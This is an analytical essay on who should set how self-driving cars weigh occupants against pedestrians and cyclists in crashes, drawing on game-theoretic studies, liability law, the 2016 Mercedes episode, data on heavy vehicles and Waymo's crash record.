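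In one experiment with 276 participants, the researchers set the risk of serious injury to the driver and to the pedestrians separately, each at 10%, 50% or 90%. People were more willing to swerve when the driver's risk was low and when the pedestrians' risk was high. In another experiment, 111 people said how high the pedestrians' risk would have to be before they would swerve. The threshold rose with the driver's risk, but more slowly, so people would accept a somewhat greater risk to the driver than to the pedestrians. With five pedestrians, a strictly impartial car would swerve once each pedestrian's risk passed a fifth of the driver's.

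In the last experiment, the researchers varied how the other drivers behaved. Participants swerved more often when the others did and less often when the others protected themselves, but they did not all converge on protecting the driver. That lack of convergence counts against the claim that selfishness is inevitable. But the influence of other drivers supports part of Gogoll and Müller's account, in which moral drivers copy selfish neighbours. The participants also risked nothing, which makes it easy to be generous.

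Another experiment suggests that handing decisions to software doesn't have to make people more selfish. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, participants played a game in which a group had to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. They cooperated more, and their groups succeeded more often, when an artificial agent played for them. However, the stakes were very different from those of a choice about one's own death.

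Suppose the drift stops halfway, with half the cars selfish and half impartial. In the two-outsider game the average risk is then 1.5r, so there is still a loss, and it is unfairly distributed. Selfish owners run a risk of r, while impartial owners run 2r, because they face the same danger from other people's cars and an extra one from their own. A compulsory rule would at least stop people from running a higher risk because they chose to be impartial.

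Some recent work on ordinary driving gives more reason to expect cooperation without compulsion. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) examined real lane changes involving self-driving and human-driven vehicles. It found conflicts between individual and collective interest in about 4% of situations for the vehicle changing lanes and 11% for the vehicle affected. Most were prisoner's dilemmas or stag hunts. In a stag hunt, cooperating is the best response to someone who cooperates, so people who trust each other need no law to make them do it. In the paper's simulations, repeated lane changes made cooperation more common over time. Cooperation over crash settings is likely to be harder, because drivers can see whether someone lets them in but not how another car would behave in a crash.

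Simulated crashes are limited evidence on this question. Sell reports that Kumfer and Burgess ran 100,000 simulations of unavoidable collisions in 2015 and compared several ethical systems. The others led to between 2.88 and 7.36 times as many deaths as the utilitarian one, and the egoist system was the second deadliest. The utilitarian system picks the option with the fewest expected deaths, so it was bound to do well when the researchers counted deaths. The size of the gap depends on which crashes they included, and they did not model people choosing their settings in response to each other.

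### Paternalism over life and death

Germany's ethics commission objected to the state prescribing what a car should do in a dilemma. In passages that Bracanović quotes, it called this very paternalistic and warned that people would be "no longer autonomous but heteronomous" in life-or-death situations, meaning that someone else's rule would determine whether they lived or died.

But a ban on selfish settings mainly protects people other than the owner it restricts, so it is more like a speed limit than a ban on mountaineering. In the two-outsider game, an owner's autonomy is a weak reason to let him gain r by adding 2r to other people's risk.

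The objection is much stronger when applied to altruism. A strict mandatory setting would stop a woman travelling alone from telling her car to hit a wall rather than a child. If the rule made the car choose at random, the state would override her willingness to die without protecting anybody outside the car. A law could avoid this by limiting only how far a car may favour its occupants, and letting adults who travel alone be as generous to others as they like.

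Citizens might also vote to give up some autonomy in return for safer roads. Bracanović replies that a majority can be wrong, and that a referendum would not settle whether capital punishment, for example, is right. That is true, but a vote can give a rule authority without making it morally correct. Legislatures already decide how fast people may drive past a school, even though residents disagree about how much delay a child's safety is worth. A crash rule differs because it specifies in advance the kind of person who will die, and some people think no majority may decide that.

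### Which rule to impose

A legislature that agrees there should be one rule must still decide what to put in it. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* discusses six theories that could guide a car's decisions: deontology, virtue ethics, utilitarianism, contractualism, risk ethics and descriptive ethics. Countries may also disagree. In surveys reported in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues, 2022), most British respondents wanted a car that saved the most lives or their own family, while Japanese respondents preferred to save pedestrians.

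Gogoll and Müller hoped to avoid moral disagreement by appealing only to self-interest. Hübner and White think this argument would also justify things that most people reject. They compare it with the survival lottery, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Harris published in 1975. When two or more patients need different organs and no donor is available, a computer picks a healthy person at random, and doctors kill that person to save the patients. Each of us would be more likely to be saved by the lottery than to die in it, so a self-interested person who does not know his future ought to sign up. Almost nobody would accept such a lottery, but the same calculation would let a car mount the pavement and kill one pedestrian to save two people in the road.

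Hübner and White would keep harm minimisation for people already involved in a crash but forbid cars to drag in the uninvolved. They offer two ways of drawing the line:

- A person is uninvolved if she would have been safe had the car taken no action. On this definition the car might not be allowed to swerve into an occupied neighbouring lane.
- A person is uninvolved if she could reasonably expect to be safe where she was and had not accepted the dangers of traffic. This covers someone in a roadside café, but perhaps not the driver in the next lane.

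They deliberately do not choose between the two. Defining involvement by what happens if the car does nothing is awkward for software that continually chooses between paths, because no path counts as inaction. Protecting pavements and cafés is easier to write into a standard, and it deals with the cases that most resemble the lottery. The car would still minimise harm in most conflicts on the road itself. The objection is therefore a good reason to change Gogoll and Müller's rule, but not to let each owner choose his own.

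A predictable rule may bring a different problem, which is that outsiders learn to exploit it. Yoo and Slavkovik, in *Bayesian Game-Theoretic Modeling of Pedestrian-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction*, consider a pedestrian crossing illegally in front of a self-driving car. If all cars always give way, she can step out whenever she likes. They propose a mixture of cars that put outsiders first and cars that put occupants first, with the pedestrian unable to tell which is coming. Let c be the value to her of crossing safely, e the value of waiting and a the value of a collision. Crossing makes sense only if the share of outsider-first cars is at least:

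(e − a)/(c − a)

If a pedestrian values crossing at 1, waiting at 0 and a collision at −99, she always waits when fewer than 99% of cars put outsiders first. Yoo and Slavkovik suggest keeping the share of such cars high but below 100%.

The deterrent works because the occupant-first cars are set to risk a collision rather than wait. In the numerical example, such a car loses 0.1 from a collision and 0.2 from giving way. This is an odd kind of protection, since it mostly saves the occupants time. If enough cars put outsiders first, a pedestrian may also decide to cross and then meet a car that doesn't stop. Cars that always give way could well hold up traffic, but fines for jaywalking would be a better solution than cars that sometimes don't brake.

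### Would a compulsory rule put buyers off?

The most serious practical objection is that people may refuse to buy cars that could sacrifice them. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that a compulsory harm-minimising rule might then cause more deaths than it prevents, because people would keep driving themselves in more dangerous cars. Takaguchi and colleagues call this the "utility paradox". Their respondents in both countries were less willing to buy a car with a mandated setting than one that offered a choice.

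A compulsory impartial rule could increase road deaths even if it put off only a few buyers. Suppose a town has 100 road deaths a year when people do all the driving. If every car drove itself, there would be 10 deaths with impartial cars and 11 with selfish ones. The difference is small because dilemmas are rare. If people can choose and half the town buys selfish self-driving cars, there are 55.5 deaths, 50 from the human-driven half and 5.5 from the rest. Under the compulsory rule, 49.4% of cars would have to be self-driving to match that total. The rule would therefore increase deaths if it put off more than about 1.1% of the people who would otherwise have bought a self-driving car.

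The same figures show why buyers would be unwise to refuse impartial cars. Someone who keeps driving himself so that his car can never sacrifice him avoids, at most, his share of the 10 deaths a year that would remain with such cars, but he still faces his share of the 90 that automation would have prevented. People may refuse anyway, since a car that might sacrifice you is more frightening than a moment's inattention at the wheel. Hübner and White expect constraints that protect the uninvolved to make a compulsory rule more popular. Those constraints may reassure the public in general, but they do little for a buyer worried about his safety as an occupant, because an occupant is always involved.

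Feess and Muehlheusser (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, built a game-theoretic model of a regulator deciding how strongly self-driving cars should protect their occupants over people outside. Because people can refuse to buy the cars, the regulator has to allow rather strong protection of occupants, even though minimising harm would be better once the cars were on the road. Making the cars safer can raise the best level of occupant protection, because each additional buyer then saves more lives, or lower it, because a safer car needs less help to attract buyers. In an extension of the model, protecting occupants more also leads pedestrians and cyclists to take more care. Feess and Muehlheusser count this as a benefit, although people outside the car must take the extra care so that the car appeals more to buyers.

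The concession need not be permanent. A regulator could permit a moderate weighting in favour of occupants while self-driving cars are still competing with human drivers, and lower it as they replace those drivers. It could also subsidise impartial cars, or apply the stricter rule to robotaxis first, because riders don't have to be persuaded to buy a car. A rider who disliked the rule could still refuse the trip, but fleet operators could no longer win customers by promising to favour them over everyone else on the road.

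## The case for the maker deciding, and the pressure to sell protection

The maker's engineers have to write the software that applies the weighting, whether an occupant or a legislature chooses it. Suppose the law requires the car to weigh occupants and cyclists equally, but the software estimates every cyclist's risk at half its true level. The car will then behave as if its occupant's life counted twice as much as a cyclist's. Only someone who knows how accurate the estimates are can tell what a weighting will do on the road, and at present that is usually the maker.

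Holstein, Dodig-Crnkovic and Pelliccione (2018), in *Ethical and Social Aspects of Self-Driving Cars*, note that makers rarely publish their source code, and ask who besides the developers could understand it well enough to check it. Many choices that endanger people also have little to do with any ethical setting. Engineers decide which sensors to buy, and which to rely on when the radar shows a clear road and the camera shows an obstacle. A cheap sensor that misses pedestrians in the rain endangers them however the car weighs their safety against its occupants'.

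The maker can also test the car as a whole. Holstein and colleagues cite an estimate that self-driving cars would have to drive about 11 billion miles to show, at the usual statistical standards, that they fail less often than human drivers. Changing a single line of code might mean starting the count again. If occupants could choose among ten weightings, the maker would have ten versions of the car to test. The extra testing is a real burden, but simulation makes it much smaller, and Tesla already lets drivers choose between driving profiles.

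A company that sets one weighting for every car it sells also treats its customers alike, since no owner can gain an advantage over another by choosing a more selfish setting. But nothing obliges a maker to use a single weighting. It could instead sell stronger occupant protection as an optional extra, or build it only into its more expensive models.

None of this answers Himmelreich's point that a company may lack the authority to decide who bears the risk. The maker's best reply is that it will have to pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to choose well.

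### What product liability would reward

Product liability lets people injured by a defective product claim damages from the company behind it. According to *Mind the Gaps* (2025), a claimant has to show that the product had a defect and that the defect caused their injury. The defect can be in the manufacture, the warnings or the design, which includes how the car weighs its occupants against people outside it.

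*Governing autonomous vehicles* (2018), a review of early regulation, predicts that responsibility will shift from drivers towards vehicles, so people injured outside the car may sue the maker or the software provider. American courts have long allowed such claims. In 1969 the California Supreme Court held that a bystander could sue the maker of a defective car. It reasoned that bystanders, if anything, deserve more protection than buyers because they cannot inspect the product or choose a better one.

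A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 shows how a claim by someone outside the car might work. A human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet while trying to pull over. *Operational Agency* (2026) analyses the crash using the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law. Under the Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Waymo and Mobileye, another developer of driving software, had published safety cases in which the car makes a safe stop after a collision. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles because of the pullover manoeuvre.

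That was a fairly easy case, because stopping would not have harmed the robotaxi's occupants. A weighting is harder to judge, since any alternative that helps one side puts the other at more risk. Under a comment in the Restatement, it is not enough that another design would have saved the person suing if that design would have created equal or greater dangers elsewhere. If a car kills two cyclists to spare its occupant, the cyclists' families can point to impartial software, which would have endangered one person instead of two. The family of an occupant killed to spare the cyclists could point only to selfish software, which would have endangered two people. Under this test, a maker is safest with a weighting close to one.

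*Mind the Gaps* also mentions a test based on what consumers could reasonably expect of the product. This test is better for occupants, who may well expect a car they paid for to protect them, especially if its advertising encouraged them to. A maker that sells in several jurisdictions could therefore face conflicting incentives.

Both tests work badly for everyday risk. Suppose a slight preference for occupants raises the number of cyclists a fleet injures from 100 to 105 a year. The preference caused five of the injuries, but none of the 105 cyclists can show that hers was one of the five. A regulator with the whole fleet's records could spot the increase more easily than any one claimant.

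Damages also depend on who the victim is. American awards for a death usually account for lost earnings, so software designed to minimise payouts would take more care around high earners. *Algorithmic decision-making in AVs* (2019) warns that, to reduce liability claims, makers could favour passengers and make cars drive differently in rich and poor districts. Makers that respond only to the threat of lawsuits could end up with a weighting that nobody would defend in public.

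### Why makers gain by favouring occupants

People who buy a car expect to ride in it, usually with their families, while the pedestrians and cyclists it passes pay the maker nothing. If engineers shift a little danger from occupants to people outside, the car becomes more attractive to buyers, and rivals that refuse to do the same are at a disadvantage. Contissa and colleagues therefore expected the market to push makers towards protecting passengers.

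A very large maker might hesitate to make its cars selfish, because many of the people they endanger would be its own customers. In the earlier game where each car must kill either its occupant or two outsiders, suppose one company has a share s of the market and makes all its cars selfish. Each customer's risk from his own car falls by r, while his risk from the company's other cars rises by 2rs. Its customers are therefore safer on balance if the company has less than half the market, and in more danger if it has more than half. Even then, a buyer comparing brands would be safer in the selfish one, because his own purchase hardly changes what everyone else drives.

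Product liability reduces the temptation, but it may not remove it. Let V be the extra revenue a maker earns for each occupant death its software prevents. Let Dₒ be the damages it expects to pay when an occupant dies, and Dᵤ the damages when an outsider dies. Preventing an occupant's death is then worth V + Dₒ to the company, and preventing an outsider's death is worth Dᵤ, so the most profitable weighting is:

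(V + Dₒ)/Dᵤ

If all three are $10 million, the most profitable weighting is two. The maker counts its occupants double, even though it pays full damages for every death, because occupants' deaths also lose it sales. If half of the outsiders' claims fail, Dᵤ falls to $5 million and the weighting rises to four. But if buyers know nothing about the weighting, V is zero, and the most profitable weighting is one when the maker pays full damages for both occupants and outsiders.

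The commercial argument therefore works only if buyers can tell that a car favours them. A maker that advertised this would gain sales, but it would also give injured pedestrians strong evidence to use in court.

### Mercedes-Benz and "the one in the car"

At the Paris Motor Show in October 2016, Christoph von Hugo, who managed driver assistance and active safety systems at Mercedes-Benz, told *Car and Driver* that if only one person could be saved with certainty, the car should "save the one in the car." Morris (2016), in *Mercedes-Benz's Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*, and Auto Express, in *Mercedes autonomous cars will protect occupants before pedestrians*, both suggested that this might appeal to buyers.

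Von Hugo's own argument was that a car could sacrifice itself for people outside without knowing what would happen to them afterwards, so it should save those it knows it can save. That uncertainty is a reason to discount the benefit of swerving, but not to ignore it. Suppose swerving would certainly kill the occupant and going straight would certainly kill anyone in the car's path, but a pedestrian spared by swerving would still have a 10% chance of dying in the same accident. With one pedestrian, swerving leads to 1.1 expected deaths and going straight leads to one, which favours protecting the occupant. With two pedestrians, swerving leads to 1.2 expected deaths and going straight leads to two, so the car should still swerve.

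Mercedes's parent company, Daimler, soon said that *Car and Driver* had misquoted von Hugo. In a statement reprinted in Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians*, it denied that programmers or automated systems are "entitled to weigh the value of human lives." It said it had never decided to favour occupants, that German law did not permit choosing one person over another, and that its engineers focused on keeping cars out of such dilemmas. *Car and Driver* told Jalopnik that nobody had yet notified it of an error.

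Jalopnik thought Mercedes could not win. If it promised to save occupants, people would picture an expensive car running down someone poorer, and if it promised to save pedestrians, nobody would buy the car. A maker is safest saying nothing about how its cars weigh occupants against people outside. Daimler's statement comes close to that, because aiming to avoid dilemmas does not settle how much room a car should leave a cyclist.

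One manager defended occupant priority in unavoidable crashes in an interview, and his employer withdrew the idea within about two weeks, so the episode is not an example of a maker advertising it. Waymo doesn't promise occupant priority on its current safety page either, and emphasises injuries to people both inside and outside its cars. Neither the withdrawal nor the page shows what weighting either company uses. If makers don't disclose their weighting, their software could still favour occupants by default without buyers or pedestrians knowing.

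### What happened when makers sold bigger cars

Makers have already sold protection that endangers other people, in the form of heavier and taller vehicles. White (2002), in *The "Arms Race" on American Roads*, analysed police-reported crashes from 1995 to 1999 and estimated the effect of replacing every light truck, a category that included pickups and vans, with a car. Each year, the former truck occupants would have about 1,400 more fatal crashes, while people in smaller vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists would have about 3,700 fewer. Each fatal crash that truck occupants avoided therefore came with about 2.6 extra ones for other people.

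In the version published two years later, White (2004) raised the ratio for large vehicles to at least 4.3 and estimated that every million light trucks that replaced cars killed 34 to 93 more people a year outside those trucks. In the working paper, however, the case against big vehicles depends a good deal on which vehicles and injuries are counted. For SUVs alone the ratio was 0.44, so they prevented more fatal crashes than they caused, although that figure rests on a small number of deaths. For serious injuries, the ratio was below one even for light trucks.

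Anderson and Auffhammer (2014), in *Pounds That Kill*, isolated the effect of vehicle weight. They used more than ten million accident reports from eight states, according to their article in Access Magazine. When the striking vehicle was 1,000 pounds heavier, the risk of death in the vehicle it struck was 40% to 50% higher. The heavier vehicle's occupants gained about as much safety as other people lost, and collisions between two heavy vehicles were no safer on average than collisions between two light ones. This resembles the earlier game with one person on each side, where nobody was safer once every car was selfish. Anderson and Auffhammer put the total cost to other people at $136 billion a year, or $586 per vehicle.

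More recent figures suggest that extra weight in an already heavy vehicle now does little to protect its driver and endangers people in other cars. *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits* (2025) reports a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. Among cars below the average weight of 4,000 pounds, each extra 500 pounds meant 17 fewer driver deaths per million vehicles registered for a year, and at most one more death in the cars they hit. Among pickups above the average, the same increase prevented at most one driver's death and caused seven deaths in other cars. People may still buy heavy vehicles for protection because bigger vehicles look safer. A maker could similarly profit from software that only seemed to favour occupants.

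Pedestrians and cyclists also fare worse when hit by an SUV or light truck. Robinson, Edwards and colleagues (2025) pooled 24 studies in *Do sports utility vehicles (SUVs) and light truck vehicles (LTVs) cause more severe injuries* and found that the odds that an injury was fatal were 1.44 times as high as with a passenger car, and 1.82 times as high for children. Goodman and colleagues (2025) found in British data from 2004 to 2023 that the odds were 1.14 times as high for adults and about three times as high for children under ten.

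The height of a vehicle's front end seems to matter a great deal. In an interview with Streetsblog USA (2024), the economist Justin Tyndall estimated that limiting it to 4.1 feet would save 509 lives a year in the United States, and that a limit of 3.6 feet would save 1,350. According to ETSC's *Two new studies underline road safety risk of ever-larger cars* (2026), a *New York Times* investigation attributed a lower number, 200 to 400 additional pedestrian deaths a year, to the shift towards taller, heavier vehicles. The Drive reports that this is only about 10% of the recent increase in pedestrian deaths.

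### Why the courts did not stop it

White also asked why owners of heavy vehicles did not pay for the harm they did to others. American drivers are generally liable only if they drive carelessly, and the standard of care is the same in a pickup as in a small car. A careful driver of a heavy truck therefore pays nothing for the extra damage its weight does. In the 15 or so states that had some form of no-fault insurance, injured people largely relied on their own insurers. Many states required as little as $25,000 of liability cover. One insurer in Missouri charged owners of pickups and SUVs less for liability cover than it charged owners of cars.

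The comparison between heavy vehicles and self-driving cars is weakest on liability. Drivers were liable for most crashes involving heavy vehicles, but a maker whose software does the driving is a much more obvious defendant, and it has more money than most drivers. It is easier for an injured cyclist to argue that the software should have driven differently than that the maker should have sold a smaller truck.

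Buyers can also see a vehicle's size in the showroom, and many want the space or towing capacity anyway. They can't see how its software weighs occupants against other people, and that weighting has no other use. The pressure to protect occupants through software should therefore be weaker, unless buyers can learn from makers, reviewers or crash tests which cars do it. But fuel bills and parking spaces limit size, while a maker can change the weighting in every car overnight at almost no cost.

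Makers have also made bigger vehicles less dangerous to people in other cars. From 2009, under a voluntary agreement that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) helped arrange, they redesigned the fronts of SUVs and pickups so they would no longer ride over the crumple zones of smaller cars. In 2011–16, people in cars were 90% more likely to die in a crash with an SUV of over 5,000 pounds than in a crash with another car. By 2017–22 the difference had fallen to 20%, largely because of the redesign and stronger cars, according to IIHS. Makers can agree to protect people outside their vehicles when none of them loses sales by doing so. But the people this agreement protected were in other cars, so they were mostly car buyers themselves.

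### American rules for people outside the car

Regulators were slower to protect pedestrians than car occupants. US federal safety standards have covered seat belts and other occupant protection since the late 1960s, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has published crash-test results on how well cars protect occupants since the late 1970s. European crash-test ratings have included pedestrian protection since 1997, and European law began to require it for new models in 2005. The United States supported a UN regulation on pedestrian protection in 2008 but did not propose its own standard until September 2024. NHTSA estimated that the proposed standard, which would make vehicles' front ends less dangerous to pedestrians' heads, would save 67 lives a year. Also in 2024, the agency finalised a rule requiring automatic braking that detects pedestrians and decided to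 add pedestrian protection to its ratings.

Representative Mary Gay Scanlon sponsored a bill for federal standards on bonnet height in 2024. She told NPR in an interview published by KNKX (2024) that earlier standards had improved safety "with a focus on the people in the vehicle." GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted about 9,200 pedestrian and cyclist deaths in 2024, about 65% more than in 2010. It also found that the Transportation Department still has no method for measuring how much of the road a driver can see from a given vehicle.

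Regulators also put occupants first for decades. Their crash ratings probably strengthened the commercial pressure, because they let buyers compare how well cars protected occupants but not how much danger they posed to everyone else. A public test of self-driving software that scored only passenger safety would have the same effect.

### Whether robotaxis change the incentive

A robotaxi company doesn't have to persuade anyone to buy a car. Its riders choose a trip by price and waiting time, and few will know or ask how the software weighs their lives, which makes V small in the formula above. The operator also pays for injuries to both riders and people outside the car, directly or through its insurance premiums, so it saves money by preventing either. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a study in which Waymo's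 cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population.

A robotaxi operator also needs permission to operate. Three weeks after the San Francisco crash, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing safety and misleading information from the company. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. If an operator could lose its permit over an outsider's death, Dᵤ is far higher than any court award, and the most profitable weighting could fall below one. But the operator also has reason to fear its robotaxi killing a passenger to save somebody else, because that could frighten away customers everywhere.

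A company that runs self-driving cars built by another company is still a different kind of customer from a family. It buys thousands of vehicles, can count the injuries they cause, and may have to pay for those injuries, so it would have good reason to ask the maker for software that harms fewer people overall.

The pressure in everyday driving is harder to remove. Riders notice if a trip takes five minutes longer because the car goes around the block to avoid a left turn, and the operator loses time it could have sold to someone else. Oncoming drivers notice nothing unless there is a crash. A fleet operator may have little reason to favour its occupants in a crash, yet still take small risks with outsiders to save time.

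### What Waymo's crash record can and cannot show

Waymo publishes more detail than a simulation could offer about how a robotaxi fleet affects people outside it. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. On surface streets in its operating areas, they were in 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have been over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. These figures include crashes regardless of fault.

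| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |

TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a lower crash rate for Waymo, with 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

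These are large gains for pedestrians and cyclists, and they are evidence against the idea that Waymo protects its riders by making the streets more dangerous for everyone else. But the totals can't be divided between occupants and people outside the car, because the federal reports they come from record only the worst injury in each crash, not the number of occupants injured at each level of severity. Waymo says it counts the worst injury to anyone involved because it did not want to focus too much on the people in its own vehicles.

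Airbag deployments offer a rough substitute. Crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo itself occurred 0.05 times per million miles, 95% below the human benchmark of 1.06. For crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, the rate was 0.29, compared with a benchmark of 1.61. Subtracting gives the rate of crashes in which airbags went off only in another vehicle, which was about 0.24 for Waymo and 0.55 for the benchmark, a reduction of a little over half. People in other vehicles therefore seem to have gained less than people in the Waymo.

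An impartial car could produce this pattern too, even though it looks like favouritism, because a self-driving car can avoid running into others much more easily than it can stop them from running into it. When a driver hits the back of a stopped car, the airbags are more likely to go off in the car behind. Waymo's improvement is also smallest in front-to-rear crashes, which make up nearly half of its injury crashes.

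Lower injury totals also don't reveal how a car weighs occupants against outsiders. Suppose human drivers would injure 100 occupants and 100 outsiders over some distance. One self-driving fleet injures ten of each, and another injures four occupants and 19 outsiders. Total injuries fall by 90% and 88.5%, so both fleets look far safer than human drivers. But the second injures six fewer occupants and nine more outsiders than the first, which might result from counting an injury to an occupant as about one and a half times as bad as an injury to an outsider. Most of the improvement in both fleets comes from avoiding dangerous situations, and the weighting affects only how the remaining danger is divided.

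To detect the weighting, a regulator would need the risks the software predicted for each side whenever it chose between paths. If a car repeatedly exposed cyclists to a two-in-a-million risk of death to spare its occupant a one-in-a-million risk, its software would have to be weighting the occupant's risk at least twice as heavily as the cyclists'. Even basic crash rates are missing for many fleets. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that comparisons of crash rates depend on the mileage operators choose to publish. Its own method needs no mileage, but it can compare only the types of crashes, not how often they happen.

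## The case for no setting at all, and the case for limited choice

Whether the occupant, the state or the maker decides, the car has a rule for weighing one life against another. Bracanović, a philosopher in Zagreb, thinks it should have no such rule. Formosa (2022), in *Autonomous vehicles and ethical settings*, proposes that the state require a default rule in every car and let users change it within limits.

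### Cars that never choose between lives

Bracanović argues that personal and mandatory settings both break principles that matter to Kantians and to utilitarians, so the only remaining option is a car that cannot choose one life over another.

Bracanović expects most personal settings to be selfish. Utilitarians should object because selfish cars are partial and, by the logic of the prisoner's dilemma, will kill more people. Kantians should object to the selfish motive and to using other people merely as means, in ways they would never agree to. Bracanović can presume that a delivery driver consents to bringing him a pizza, but not to being run over so that Bracanović's car avoids crashing into a truck.

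In that example the driver's body stops the car, so he is used as a means. In most crash dilemmas, the victim isn't used this way. When a car hits a child because swerving would kill its passenger, the child is of no use to the passenger, who would have been better off if the road had been empty. Hitting the child may still be wrong, but Kant's principle doesn't obviously explain why.

Bracanović thinks a mandatory setting takes away people's autonomy and lets the state use them merely as means. Germany's ethics commission also objected to the loss of autonomy. Bracanović doesn't think it matters that a machine carries out the decision. He imagines a committee of experts who can freeze time just before a crash and discuss whether the passengers or the pedestrians should die. If they never consult the people involved, he thinks their decision is wrong for the same reason.

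His utilitarian argument against mandatory settings is more unusual, since utilitarians might be expected to favor saving the greatest number. He borrows a case from the philosopher Gilbert Harman in which five hospital patients each need a different organ and a healthy man has come in for routine tests. Killing him would save all five, but most utilitarians would refuse because people who heard about it would be afraid to go to hospital. Harris's survival lottery would spread the same fear more widely.

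Bracanović thinks a mandatory setting resembles both cases. The pedestrian it sacrifices dies only because she crossed a particular street at a particular moment and other people there outnumbered her. He thinks far more people would have reason to be afraid than in the hospital case, because nearly everyone uses the roads every day.

He gives no evidence that they would be. His stated aim is to compare the cases, and he leaves open how people would react. He considers the objection that today's accidents don't terrify anyone and that a rule that makes everyone safer should be reassuring. He answers that people may care more, perhaps irrationally, about making their own life-or-death decisions than about statistics. But chance would also determine the victims of a car with no setting. If such a car cannot stop in time, the pedestrian in front of it dies because she was crossing that street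 at that moment.

### What the car would do instead

Bracanović defines his car by what it lacks and never describes what it would physically do in a dilemma. The natural reading is that it would brake as hard as it can and stay in its lane, a policy other writers have defended for their own reasons.

One defence comes from physics. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*, points out that braking and steering both depend on the tyres' limited grip. A car that swerves has less grip left for braking, so any collision happens at a higher speed. If braking and steering together require more grip than the tyres have, the car skids.

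Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead. The road is dry, and full braking slows the car by 8 metres per second every second. If the car brakes in a straight line, it hits her at about 21 km/h. If it uses 60% of its grip to steer, it still has 80% for braking, because the two forces act at right angles. When it reaches her, it has moved about two metres sideways, enough to miss her, but it is still travelling at 29 km/h towards whatever is beside the road.

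Davnall concludes that when only one vehicle is involved, braking in a straight line is always the least risky option. That seems too strong, even on figures the paper quotes. A driver in a 30 mph frontal impact has about a 3% chance of dying. A familiar road-safety statistic, which Davnall considers a simplification, puts the chance at about 20% for a pedestrian hit at that speed. If the car were certain to hit a wall squarely, swerving would endanger its occupant much less than braking would endanger the pedestrian. But a swerving car may spin, and if the impact is on the driver's side, the driver's risk at 30 mph rises to 25%. Braking is therefore the better policy only as long as software can't reliably control the swerve.

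Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, argues that a car should brake by default until it can predict well enough how other people, including those it hasn't detected, would react if it left its lane. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, but he wrote the article as a doctoral student and it gives his own views. Davnall notes that braking also gives manufacturers a reasonable legal defence.

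In *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Lawlor (2021) argues that a self-driving car should not swerve into a "safe space" if that would put somebody there at more than a negligible risk. Safe spaces include pavements, crossings and anywhere else a person is entitled to be. In one of his examples, a woman runs across the road and gets safely past the lane of an approaching car, but five friends follow her too late. Swerving to save the five would kill either the woman, who had judged the gap correctly, or another friend who had sensibly stayed on the pavement. Lawlor objects that cars programmed to swerve would let people endanger others by running into the road.

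Lawlor counts the car as a safe space too. On this view, if five pedestrians run in front of the car on a mountain road, it should brake, even though it will still hit them, rather than drive off the cliff and kill only its one passenger.

### Braking is also a choice about risk

In the mountain case, a braking car does the same thing as an egoist car. The two will often act alike in cities too, where the person in the car's path is usually on foot and the occupants have seat belts and airbags. Whoever programs the car to brake in its lane knows in advance that much of the danger will fall on pedestrians.

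But braking does not always favour occupants. In Lawlor's example, a truck suddenly appears in the path of a car carrying five people. If the car stays in its lane, there is a 90% chance of a collision, in which each occupant would have a 40% chance of dying. That comes to 1.8 expected deaths. Swerving onto the pavement carries a 1% chance of killing a pedestrian. Lawlor would still have the car stay in its lane. A car that compared expected deaths would stay only if it counted the pedestrian's life more than 180 times as heavily as an occupant's.

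The truck case is also a problem for Bracanović's claim that cars with no setting would kill fewer people than selfish cars. A selfish car would swerve, causing 0.01 expected deaths instead of 1.8. If emergencies like this were common enough, selfish cars would kill fewer people overall. Bracanović gives no figures on how common they are.

He could fairly answer that braking in lane doesn't rank anyone's life, because the car would do the same thing whether there was one person ahead or five, whoever they were. This makes it different from a weighting, and it makes the car easier to predict. But it is still a rule about who will be hit, and it would have to be compulsory, since otherwise makers could go on selling cars with settings. An occupant who wanted to hit the wall to save a child would lose that choice, just as under a strict mandatory setting.

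The rule also covers only emergencies. Krügel and Uhl argue that "hitting the brakes" does not settle how a car should distribute risk in regular traffic. For example, it cannot determine how much room to leave a cyclist. Whether software could decide that without any weighting is partly a technical question.

### The deaths a setting could prevent

In *Self-Driving Vehicles, Autonomy and Justice*, Bracanović (2024) concedes that a mandatory setting would save more lives than no setting. In an example with invented numbers, self-driving cars cut annual deaths from 100 to 50, and ethics settings would save another 25 lives.

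In the earlier article, he replies that it matters how lives are saved. Torturing kidnappers, paying ransoms and punishing people collectively might all save lives, yet many people reject them. He also thinks sacrificing a random individual for the majority is as unfair as putting pedestrians as a group at greater risk.

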